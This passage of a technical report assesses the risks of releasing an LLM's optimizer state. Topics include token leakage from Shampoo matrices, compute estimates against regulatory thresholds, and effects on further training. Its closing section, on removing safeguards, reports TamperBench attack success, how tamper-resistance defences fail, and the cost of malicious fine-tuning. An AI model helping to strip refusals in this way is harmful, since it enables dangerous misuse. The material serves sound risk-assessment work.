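The matrices that the optimizer Shampoo keeps show which gradients are related, which Adam's $v$ does not. For a gradient matrix $G$, entry $(i, j)$ of $GG^\top$ is the dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $G$. A large positive entry means that the training data tended to push both rows in the same direction. The diagonal entries are sums of squared gradients, much like the row sums in Mahdavinia and colleagues' compressed file, so the new information is in the off-diagonal entries. Li and colleagues leave this kind of optimizer state to future work, and apparently no one has published a measurement of what it discloses.

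In theory, these matrices could expose training text in a way that $v$ can't. Squaring each entry separately, as Adam does for $v$, destroys the structure that the *DAGER* attack exploits, but multiplying $G$ by its own transpose preserves it:

$$GG^\top = X^\top D D^\top X$$

Here $X$ contains the token vectors and $D$ the error signals, so every column of the product is a weighted sum of token vectors, as in the gradient. The original Shampoo never lets these products decay. If someone used it to fine-tune a model of width 4,096 on fewer than 4,096 tokens in total, an attacker could test the whole vocabulary against the saved matrix and recover tokens from the entire run. The attacker would have to subtract the small constant that Shampoo adds to the diagonal at the start and allow for changes in the token vectors during training. A single pretraining batch exceeds the 4,096-token limit,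 so the danger is confined to very small fine-tunes.

### Tracing a model's behaviour to its data

Data-attribution methods estimate how much a training example affects a model's answer to a particular question. The simplest ones compare gradients. If training on an example would move the weights in a direction that also reduces the loss on the question, the example counts as helpful. Adam changes the direction of each step, so Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, compare the question's gradient with the update that Adam would make:

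$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z') = \sum_i \bar\eta_i \cos\left(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\right)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the question, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during pass $i$ over the data, and $\Gamma$ is the Adam update for $z$, calculated from the saved $m$ and $v$. The method was designed to choose data for fine-tuning. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, training on the highest-scoring 5% often gave better results than training on the whole pool. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) reuses these scores to compare several ways of choosing examples.

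TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), applies the idea to pretraining data. It rescales each gradient using the second moments from Adafactor, an optimizer similar to Adam that uses less memory, so that a few weights with very large gradients don't dominate the comparison.

Neither use depends much on the developer's own optimizer state. *LESS* took its moments from a short warm-up run of four passes over a random 5% of the data. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of attribution methods, runs TrackStar without the second-moment correction and relies on another correction calculated from the examples' gradients. The user also has to supply the candidate text, which these methods score whether or not the developer trained on it. A published $v$ might make the scores more faithful to the original run, but it wouldn't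 turn them into a list of training examples.

### What a recipient can estimate from the weights

Anyone with the weights and some text can compute a Fisher diagonal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this took between 2.5 seconds for the image classifier and about 14 hours for all the models in the task-similarity test, while loading a saved $v$ took less than a second. A published $v$ can therefore save a recipient hours of computing, but this is a modest saving for anyone equipped to fine-tune a large model.

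Estimating how sensitive a model's layers are doesn't require the developer's text. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (Xia, 2026) used eight sequences of 64 random tokens to estimate the sensitivity of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. The most sensitive layer scored about 1,700 times as high as the least sensitive. On five of six mathematics benchmarks, merging the model according to these scores matched or beat a method that needed real data. Xia writes that random tokens rank the layers in nearly the same order as real data from the model's field, but the section cited for this claim contains no such comparison. Ranking a few dozen layers is also much easier than ranking billions of individual weights.

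A recipient who wanted text closer to the original data could have the model generate it and compute the Fisher diagonal on that. This would work best for a model that has only been pretrained, because chatbot training changes the kind of text a model produces.

Mahdavinia and colleagues' measurements suggest that the broad pattern in a $v$-based map comes mostly from the base model, which all their models shared, and that the training data adds a smaller but measurable difference. In one attention layer of their mathematics and code models, the largest entries of each map were about 10,000 times the smallest. But when they compared the two models weight by weight, the larger value was less than five times the smaller for almost all weights. The ratios were even smaller, close to 1, for two code models trained on the same data with different learning-rate schedules.

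That smaller difference could matter if the developer trained on data with no public equivalent, such as patient records in an unusual format or code in a company's internal programming language. Public text might rarely activate the parts of the model that handle such material, so an outsider's estimate would understate their importance. In *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging*, Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025) train an image model on a series of tasks without keeping the old data, and use the saved $v$ to protect the weights that the earlier tasks relied on. A published $v$ could likewise partly stand in for private data that the recipient never sees.

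Someone could also try to guess the subject of a private dataset by comparing a published $v$ with arrays from their own fine-tunes on medical, legal or financial text. Li and colleagues' results make this plausible, although they compared models they had trained themselves from the same starting point. For most models, it would be easier to ask the model a few well-chosen questions.

### Tokens and compute

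The weights show how many parameters a model has but not how much text the developer trained it on. A training state can supply the missing figure, because the number of steps times the batch size gives the number of tokens. A standard approximation then gives the amount of computation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program computes the gradient.

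GPT-NeoX-20B is a good example because its settings are public. Weights & Biases' *Igoro's group workspace*, a page on an experiment-tracking site, shows the configuration EleutherAI used for a branch of the run. It is set up for 96 GPUs, with eight sharing each copy of the model, which makes 12 copies. Each copy processed four passages at a time, 32 times before every update, so a batch contained 12 × 4 × 32 = 1,536 passages. Black and colleagues give 1,538, a negligible difference.

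At 3.15 million tokens per batch, the 150,000 steps cover about 472 billion tokens. With 20.55 billion parameters, the formula gives $5.8\times10^{22}$ operations. Rounding to 3.1 million tokens and 20 billion parameters gives 465 billion tokens and $5.6\times10^{22}$ operations.

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models above $10^{26}$. GPT-NeoX-20B is about 170 times below the European threshold and 1,700 times below the Californian one. But suppose a company released a 100-billion-parameter model without saying how much text it had used, and the training state suggested 20 trillion tokens. Anyone could then calculate a total of $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations,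 which is above the European threshold. The company might not welcome this disclosure, but it would help regulators and the public.

The estimate can be wrong for several reasons. Converting the step count to a token count requires the batch size, which some developers increase during the run. If the developer restarted the optimizer for a later stage of training, the counter may cover only that stage. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ should count only those.

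### The planned length of an unfinished run

Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the planned end of training. A checkpoint from the middle of the run then shows how far along that curve the run had got. Leaving out the warm-up, the learning rate at step $t$ of a planned $T$ is

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac12(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

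and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{\pi t}{\arccos\left(\dfrac{2\alpha_t-\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}\right)}$$

For example, a run's learning rate might follow a cosine curve from $10\times10^{-5}$ at the first step to $1\times10^{-5}$ at the last. If the state from step 50,000 has a rate of $7.75\times10^{-5}$, the cosine at that step is (2 × 7.75 − (10 + 1)) / (10 − 1) = 0.5. The angle is therefore $\pi/3$, a third of the $\pi$ covered by the full schedule, so the developer planned 150,000 steps.

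The calculation would often be unnecessary. EleutherAI's configuration lists the planned length as 150,000 steps for both training and learning-rate decay. Deleting the configuration and the scheduler's file wouldn't necessarily hide the planned length, because PyTorch, the library used for much of this training, normally saves the current learning rate, the decay rates and the weight decay in the same file as Adam's moments.

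Other schedules disclose less. A warm-up-stable-decay schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. A state saved during the constant phase does not reveal the run's planned length unless the configuration includes it. Even a cosine schedule shows only the length the developer originally planned, which may differ from the actual length. BLOOM's team, for example, stopped early.

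### Estimating gradient noise

The two moments together can also indicate how noisy the gradients were. The following estimate is derived from Adam's update rule, and no published work appears to have tested it on a released optimizer state.

Think of each batch gradient as a true gradient, which the whole dataset would produce, plus random noise from the choice of batch. Let $S$ be the squared length of the true gradient and $N$ the average squared length of the noise (not the parameter count from the compute formula). Each squared batch gradient has an average total of $S+N$, so adding up all the entries of $v$ gives

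$$\sum_i v_i \approx S + N$$

The first moment averages the gradients before anyone squares them, which cancels most of the noise but leaves the true gradient intact:

$$\sum_i m_i^2 \approx S + \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,N$$

With a $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the fraction is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.053. Suppose the entries of $v$ sum to 0.20 and the squared entries of $m$ sum to 0.02. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.947$N$ = 0.18, so $N$ is 0.19 and $S$ is 0.01, which makes the noise 19 times as strong as the true gradient.

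Multiplying that ratio by the batch size gives the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which the noise and the true gradient would be equally strong. With batches the size of GPT-NeoX-20B's, a ratio of 19 would mean a noise scale of about 60 million tokens. Developers use the noise scale to judge how large a batch is worth using, since enlarging the batch far beyond it saves few training steps.

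The derivation assumes that the true gradient and the noise stay the same over the periods that $m$ and $v$ cover, and that the batches are independent random samples. If the true gradient changes direction within the ten-step window of $m$, part of it cancels and the estimate of $S$ is too low. Gradient clipping does not change the ratio if it shrinks every batch gradient by the same factor, but in practice the factor varies. The result is also sensitive to small errors, because half of the 0.02 in the example is leftover noise. The ratio would be about 24 instead of 19 if the true total were 10% lower, and about 15.5 if it were 10% higher.

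A recipient could also estimate the noise scale without the moments, probably more reliably, by computing gradients at the published weights on several batches of public text. That estimate would apply to the public text, and the moments would add only the value for the developer's own data at that point in the run.

### Training settings as trade secrets

A company may worry more about competitors than regulators. Good training settings are expensive to find, because testing many combinations on a large model means training it many times. Black and colleagues considered such a search impractical for a 20-billion-parameter model. They saved a good deal of work by relying on settings OpenAI had published for GPT-3, using the batch size of the 175-billion-parameter version and choosing a learning rate between those of the 13- and 175-billion-parameter versions.

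Trade-secret law in the United States and the European Union protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that published its settings in a training state would lose that protection, even if it hadn't noticed the settings were there.

Besides numerical settings, configuration files can reveal details of a developer's hardware, data and other experiments. The file for GPT-NeoX-20B includes the arrangement of the GPUs and the path to the training data, which contains the dataset's name. The web page that hosts it also lists configuration files with names such as "20B_code" and "20B_math", which suggest further experiments with code and mathematics. This did EleutherAI no harm, because it had chosen to work in the open. At a company, the same kinds of entries could reveal a confidential data source or an unannounced product.

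These files can also correct published training settings, which would help anyone trying to reproduce the model. Black and colleagues give the learning rate as $0.97\times10^{-5}$ in their text and $9.7\times10^{-5}$ in a table, and the configuration matches the table. The weight decay is 0.1 in the configuration and 0.01 in the paper, but EleutherAI may have changed this setting for the branch.

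Most of the sensitive settings are in small, separate files, so a developer could publish $m$ and $v$ without the configuration, the logs or the data loader's state. The developer would also have to remove the settings that PyTorch saves alongside the moments. A user who wanted to resume the run exactly would then have to ask for the withheld files and settings.

### Clues to capability

Compute and sensitivity maps are poor substitutes for testing a model. Anyone who downloads a training state also has the weights and can run any tests they like. A few standard tests were informative about Mahdavinia and colleagues' specialist models. The mathematics model scored 0.316 on a set of competition problems, while the other four scored between 0.170 and 0.199. On a programming test, the code model scored 0.788 and two of the others scored zero. The $v$ arrays of the mathematics and code models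 had broadly similar patterns and did not indicate how well either model performed.

Compute is only a rough guide to capability, even for models of similar size. Black and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B improved far more than comparable GPT-3 and FairSeq models when given five worked examples in the prompt. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the number of steps and the batch size.

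For openly developed models, the training state also repeats much of what the developer has published. The papers on GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM give the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the amount of training. Outsiders would learn more from the training state of a model whose developer had released the weights but kept the training details private.

If a training run is unfinished, its schedule can help an intruder forecast how good the final model will be. Suppose an intruder steals the weights and optimizer state a third of the way through a company's largest run. Testing the weights would show what the model can do now. The schedule would show how much more training the company planned, and the intruder could combine this with the recorded losses to estimate the finished model's performance. A rival or a foreign government might value that forecast, but it would come from a few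 lines of settings and logs, and the terabytes of moments would add little.

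## Whether an inherited optimizer state makes further training cheaper

How much an optimizer state would save someone who downloads it depends on the training they plan to do. Some people want to resume the original run exactly where it stopped. Others want to continue pretraining on new text, often billions of tokens, to bring the model up to date or teach it another language. Most want to fine-tune the model on a small dataset for a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

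The saved optimizer state is necessary only for resuming a run exactly. Researchers who retrace part of a run, or branch from it as Oba and colleagues did with SwaFlow, therefore need the original files. A fresh optimizer state may be good enough for people who continue pretraining or fine-tune, because they only need the training to go well.

### A fresh Adam's first steps

When Adam starts with empty moments, its first update moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, in whichever direction the first batch happens to push. Later updates are smaller, because gradients from different batches often disagree and $m$ averages out much of the disagreement. If a weight's gradients were pure noise, the typical (root-mean-square) size of its update at step $t$ after a fresh start would be about

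$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1^t}{1-\beta_1^t}}$$

With a $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the size of a normal update settles at 23% of the learning rate, so the first update is more than four times as large. A few oversized steps in poorly chosen directions can noticeably degrade a model that already works well.

Warm-up deals with this by gradually raising the learning rate from near zero. The last column of the table assumes 100 warm-up steps.

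| Step after a fresh start | Typical update, as a share of the current learning rate | Typical update with warm-up, as a share of the peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 2% |
| 10 | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 26% | 5% |
| 50 | 23% | 12% |
| 100 | 23% | 23% |

$m$ settles before the learning rate is high enough to do harm. The second moment also becomes usable quickly, even with a $\beta_2$ of 0.999. After 100 steps, a fresh $v$ is an average of 100 squared gradients, so each entry has a random error of about 14%, compared with 23% for a fully settled $v$ with a $\beta_2$ of 0.95.

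Skipping the warm-up seems to do no lasting harm in a long training run. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) continued training the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a new dataset of 297 billion tokens, with warm-ups lasting 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of that data. Without a warm-up, the loss spiked in the first few steps, but after 50 billion tokens the length of the warm-up made no significant difference.

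Gupta and colleagues also found a problem that a saved optimizer state would probably not fix. Pretraining usually ends at a low learning rate, and people who continue it often raise the rate so that the model learns the new material faster. When the researchers did this on the original dataset, the loss still rose, and the models didn't fully recover within 50 billion tokens. The higher learning rate therefore appears to have caused much of the damage.

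### Continued pretraining with and without the saved state

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of an inherited state. The researchers pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and then continued training on 40 billion tokens of SlimPajama, another collection. One run kept the optimizer state at the switch and the other dropped it. Both raised the learning rate again and then lowered it on the same schedule. The runs differed slightly at first but ended with similar losses, and the researchers attributed the remaining difference to chance.

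Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this because of the decay rates. With a $\beta_1$ of 0.9 and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, new gradients soon replace the old ones in both averages. They put the old state's share after 1,000 steps at less than 0.0044%, which is correct but far too cautious because it matches a decay rate of 0.99. At 0.95, the old state's share of $v$ falls below 0.0044% in about 200 steps, and its share of $m$ falls below that in about 100. With batches the size of BLOOM's, 40 billion tokens would take roughly 9,500 steps, so the inherited moments would have a negligible share after the first 2% of the run.

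A later, larger study supports the result from one small model, which would be thin evidence on its own. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) started from a model pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and continued training for another 300 billion. It reports a "negligible difference in evaluation accuracy" between loading the optimizer state and starting a new one, but gives no figures for the comparison. The main experiments loaded the state, and the paper says its findings should also hold for people who don't have one. Its recommended schedule begins at the lowest learning rate of the original run, where the oversized first steps of a fresh Adam optimizer would do little damage.

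Ibrahim and colleagues also dropped the optimizer state in all their main experiments, because developers of open models rarely publish it. In one experiment, a 10-billion-parameter model matched a model trained from scratch on both the old and new datasets, with much less computation. Its training used a suitable learning-rate schedule and mixed some of the old text in with the new. This result makes a large benefit from keeping the optimizer state unlikely, although the experiment didn't compare kept and dropped states.

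Some training recipes clear the optimizer state on purpose during a run. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, found that this helps substantially when the program stores the moments in bf16 or a less precise format, and often much less when it stores them in full precision. This is because, with a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, each step changes $v$ so little that, by their calculation, about 95% of updates in bf16 round back to the number already stored. Their approximation implies that $v$ then takes about 18,500 steps to respond to a change, instead of 1,000. A published $v$ in bf16 could therefore be badly out of date, and a recipient might do better to discard it.

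The argument from decay rates doesn't apply to every optimizer. The original Shampoo's matrices never decay, so a recipient couldn't rebuild them from a few hundred new batches. Whether losing them would slow further training is unknown, since none of the tests above involved them.

### Fine-tuning

A fine-tune may last only a few hundred steps, so the first 100 matter more than in a long continuation. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing ordinary fine-tuning from a language model's pretraining moments with fine-tuning from a fresh optimizer state. There are reasons to think the inherited state could even be worse.

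One of them is batch size. Mahdavinia and colleagues showed that $v$ is roughly the Fisher diagonal divided by the number of examples in a batch. A $v$ from pretraining batches of 2,048 passages would therefore be about 64 times too small for a fine-tune with batches of 32. Adam divides by the square root of $v$, so its updates would be too large until $v$ adjusted to the new batch size. The saved step counter would make this worse, because a high step count effectively turns off Adam's correction for incomplete averages.

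How long the problem lasts depends on $\beta_2$. If the gradients are again mostly noise, the typical update ten steps into the fine-tune would be about six times its settled size with a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, compared with 1.4 times for a freshly initialized Adam. This is because the first moment, $m$, adapts to the new, noisier gradients within a few steps, while $v$ needs hundreds. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, $v$ adapts fast enough to keep the typical update below twice its settled size. The pretraining $m$ would not help either, because it points in the direction that would have improved predictions on the last few batches of web text.

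A saved state also fits only the weights that came with it. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rewrote the weights of a 31-million-parameter model without changing its outputs and then continued training. With fresh moments, the edited model's final perplexity was 0.277 higher than that of an unedited control. With the original moments converted to match the new weights, it was 0.058 higher than that of a control that had also kept its state. The two figures have different controls, so their difference doesn't measure the value of keeping the state. They suggest that someone who modifies a model before training it further should convert the moments too.

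Evidence from within a single fine-tune agrees with the tests on continued pretraining. *MISA* (2025) describes a method that saves memory by training only some parts of a model at a time and discarding their optimizer states when it moves on to others. To measure the effect of discarding the states, the researchers also ran a version that stored each part's state and restored it later. For Llama 3 8B on a mathematics dataset, restoring the states had no significant effect on the fine-tuning loss. In pretraining, restoring them made perplexity worse, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

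### A transferred state in speech recognition

In one experiment, giving a model an optimizer state from elsewhere had a clear benefit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tuned speech-recognition models on five Chinese dialects, using 250,000 recordings in 391 updates and deliberately omitting warm-up. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the models' transcripts became incoherent within the first few updates. One model transcribed a Hakka sentence as the Chinese words for "today only", repeated over and over. Two of the three models soon recovered.

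To avoid the collapse, the researchers then trained one copy of the model, the teacher, for ten updates and copied its AdamW state to a second copy, the student, which still had its original weights. At first the student applied only the teacher's updates, scaled down to an eighth of their size. Its own updates gradually took over, reaching full strength at step 70. The student avoided the early collapse in both models where it had been severe, but it still lost accuracy on standard Mandarin later in training, much as the teacher had.

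It is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the AdamW state, because the student also took much smaller steps at first, as in a warm-up. In a separate test, an ordinary warm-up over 2% of the run, or about eight steps, prevented most of the collapse in one model and reduced it in the other. Runs with and without the warm-up finished with similar error rates.

Also, the transferred state came from ten updates on the dialect recordings (2.6% of the fine-tune), not from pretraining. Anyone with the weights and the new data could produce an equivalent, so a developer who withholds the pretraining state doesn't deprive them of any benefit this kind of state provides.

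### Small networks in which the state mattered

The largest reported saving comes from *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (Hoover, James and colleagues, 2026), which trained small classifiers on artificial data that shifted slightly at each of 400 time points. Starting each time point from the previous weights and Adam state cut the number of passes over the data needed to converge by a factor of about nine.

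This is weak evidence about language models. The networks had 17 or 27 parameters, and in most of the tasks each dataset differed from the last by only about a hundredth of a slow cycle, so the old gradients still predicted the new ones well. The paper also gives inconsistent explanations for the saving. In one passage it credits the Adam state, and in another a package that also includes the inherited weights, a penalty on sudden changes and, for some networks, weight decay. Starting from weights that already nearly solve the task would by itself save a lot of training.

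*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) gives better evidence that the state can influence the first few updates. The researchers trained small networks to compress two related signals and then reconstruct both. Two groups of networks with different training histories reached the same accuracy, each reconstructing one signal better than the other. The researchers then trained both groups for ten updates that favoured the signal they had reconstructed less well.

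With its own Adam state, the first group reduced its error on that signal from 0.81 to 0.57, while the second group's error fell from 0.82 to 0.70. On a scale of relative accuracy from −1 to 1, the first group shifted 0.195 further. This gap shrank to 0.010 when both groups started with a fresh Adam state. Most of the gap came from the second moment, $v$. In another set of networks, swapping $v$ between the groups changed the gap from 0.197 to −0.127, while swapping the first moment, $m$, barely changed it.

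These gaps show that $v$ can speed up or slow down the next few steps, depending on the training history that produced it. They don't show that an inherited state beats a fresh one, because they come from comparing one training history with another. An attacker might exploit this effect by supplying an altered state, but someone who downloads an unaltered state can't know in advance whether it will help.

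The effect was also temporary. The slower group had caught up after 50 to 100 updates, and by update 500 the gap was close to zero. These networks used a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, so gradients from before the switch still had about 40% of the weight in $v$ at update 500. The groups probably converged because they had learned the same task, well before the old gradients had faded from $v$.

*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026), another study of small networks, found even less influence. It combined weights from different training runs, then continued training with fresh moments, the recipient run's moments, or the donor run's moments. The main results were the same in all three cases, and the moments had only a secondary effect.

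### Checkpoints from before the learning rate falls

When fine-tuning from a full training state produces a better model than usual, the improvement may come from the weights rather than the optimizer's moments. Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model's predictions. If the training state was saved before that decline, its weights can be easier to fine-tune.

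Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared three schedules that lower the learning rate with one that holds it constant after the warm-up. They fine-tuned every model to follow instructions, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. Some experiments included mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text between pretraining and fine-tuning. The table compares the constant schedule with the best result from any schedule that lowered the rate.

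| Experiment | Loss before fine-tuning (lower is better) | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B model | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B model, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B model, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B model, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B model, 2 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 500 billion | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

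In all six experiments, the constant schedule was worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards, by a modest 0.3 to 1.4 points.

Yano and colleagues attribute these results to the shape of the loss around the final weights. Lowering the learning rate lets the model settle into a narrow valley, where it predicts well but small changes to the weights, such as those made by fine-tuning, make the predictions much worse. The researchers found that the total curvature of the loss was two to three times as high when the learning rate had been lowered. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, higher curvature went with lower scores after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but this is based on only a handful of learning-rate schedules.

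But an earlier checkpoint isn't always better. Gupta and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia from three points in its original run, which had a cosine schedule, and the last one gave the best results on the new text. The earlier checkpoints had a higher learning rate but had also been trained on less text, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, chose a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had decayed when it continued training DeepSeek-V2 on another 6 trillion tokens.

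A developer can provide this benefit without releasing the optimizer state, by publishing the weights from before the learning rate declines. Yano and colleagues recommend releasing models trained without such a decline. A series of full training states, like Pythia's, includes weights from before the decline, but a series of weights-only checkpoints from the same steps would include them too.

### Using the same optimizer as in pretraining

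The choice of optimizer for fine-tuning also matters, and its effect too is easy to confuse with that of an inherited state. In May 2026, two papers reported that models do better when fine-tuned with the same kind of optimizer they were trained with.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia articles. The table shows perplexity after fine-tuning divided by perplexity before, so lower is better.

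| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, low-rank adapters | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, low-rank adapters | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the matching optimizer gave better results in both cases. The difference was larger for Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with a version of Adam. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it solved 61.7% of test problems with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With adapters, which limit how far the model can move from its original weights, it scored about 59.6% with either optimizer.

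In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied forgetting, the loss of general ability while a model learns something new. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on mathematics, instructions and code with many learning rates. For the same amount of learning, the models forgot least with the optimizer used to pretrain them. Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, also forgot least with AdamW. The researchers' explanation is that each optimizer leaves a characteristic pattern in the model's internal activity, and updates from the same optimizer disturb that pattern less.

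A much larger study, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, November 2026), confirmed only half of this. It included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tunes on models with 30 million to 600 million parameters. AdamW was consistently better for fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW, but neither optimizer was consistently better for models pretrained with Muon. Given enough pretraining data, the AdamW-pretrained models also learned more and forgot less in fine-tuning than the Muon-pretrained ones, even though the latter had lower loss beforehand.

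All three papers compare types of optimizer. To benefit from using the same type as the developer, a recipient only needs to know which type that was, and the developer can name it in the model card.

### The saving as a share of the cost

An inherited state could plausibly save at most the warm-up. A 100-step warm-up is 10% of a 1,000-step fine-tune and 0.1% of a 100,000-step continuation. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the model learns nothing during the warm-up. The learning rate averages about half its peak over those steps, so if progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, the possible saving is closer to 5% and 0.05%. Even with an inherited state, the new run would still need to raise the learning rate gradually if it starts well above the rate at which the old run ended.

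A warm-up of 100 steps is long for a small fine-tune. At the 2% that Wang and colleagues tested, a 1,000-step fine-tune would have only 20 warm-up steps. Ibrahim and colleagues give a usual range for pretraining of 0.1% to 0.5% of all steps, which would be 100 to 500 steps in a run of 100,000.

Running 10% of a small fine-tune takes very little computing time. For GPT-NeoX-20B with batches of 32 examples of 500 tokens each, 100 steps need about $2\times10^{17}$ operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Eight GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would finish them in about a minute. The full download is 229 GB larger than the weights alone, and fetching the extra data over a one-gigabit connection would take about half an hour. The same arithmetic applies to someone who fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards.

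The continuation takes more compute, but the optimizer state saves a smaller fraction of it. With 96 such GPUs and the original run's batches of 3.15 million tokens, 100 steps would take about 17 minutes and all 100,000 would take nearly 12 days.

Someone who wants fully accumulated moment estimates before changing any weights can also produce them by running Adam on the new data with the learning rate set to zero. A hundred steps of this take as much compute as the warm-up they replace. Unlike the developer's optimizer state, the resulting $m$ and $v$ would match the new data and batch size.

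## Whether optimizer states help someone remove a model's safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, or teach it a harmful skill that it lacks. This is called malicious fine-tuning. Publishing the optimizer state would make it noticeably cheaper only if three things were true:

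1. The attacker trains all the model's weights, with an optimizer that can load the saved state.
2. Training from the saved state takes fewer steps than training from a fresh one.
3. Those steps are a significant part of what the attack costs.

There are reasons to doubt all three. On the number of steps, a saved state gave no lasting benefit in the tests of continued pretraining, and nobody seems to have published a direct test for ordinary fine-tuning, malicious or not.

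### Attackers who train adapters

Many attackers would have no use for the old state because they would train low-rank adapters instead of the original weights. If $B$ and $A$ are an adapter's two thin matrices, the weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

The adapter matrices $B$ and $A$ did not exist during pretraining, so the saved optimizer state contains no moments for them. For a square weight matrix of width 4,096, the state has about 16.8 million entries in each of $m$ and $v$, but none correspond to the 131,072 entries in a rank-16 adapter.

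An attacker could calculate the missing first moment for $B$ by multiplying the saved $m$ by $A^\top$, because the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$, where $G$ is the gradient for $W$. This doesn't work for $v$, because squaring an entry of $GA^\top$ produces products of different entries of $G$, and $v$ holds only the squares of single entries. Even the converted $m$ would be of little use, since it describes the last few batches of the developer's training and almost disappears within about 44 steps.

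Liu and colleagues argue from their theory that adapters generally can't achieve the best balance between learning something new and forgetting old abilities, so an attacker might prefer to train all the weights. Few attackers could do this for the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training them all with Adam would take about 45 TB of memory, or more than 300 GPUs with 141 GB each.

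### The cost of removing refusals

Attackers can already remove a model's safeguards quickly with only the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of attack. It scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance, and selected attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than 10%. The most effective attack on each model produced a score above 0.74, even for five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had modified to resist tampering.

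The limit on lost ability matters because some attacks make the model comply with every request but damage it so badly that its answers are of little use.

Claims that a model resists the removal of its safeguards have often been too optimistic. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

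If an attack takes 300 steps and 2% of them are warm-up, a saved optimizer state could replace at most six steps. For an 8-billion-parameter model with batches of 16,000 tokens, one GPU can run those six steps in about 12 seconds.

Finding an attack that works takes longer than running it. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations for each attack on each model. Inherited moments might lengthen that search because they suit the developer's data and batch size, so the attacker would have to find settings that work despite the mismatch.

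The state could also work against the attacker. If a developer publishes the state for a model's final weights, and training ended by teaching the model to refuse, $m$ points towards more refusals. The attacker's first few updates would then partly strengthen the behaviour they were meant to remove. A state saved at the end of pretraining avoids this problem, but it belongs to an earlier set of weights.

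### Teaching a model what its developer left out

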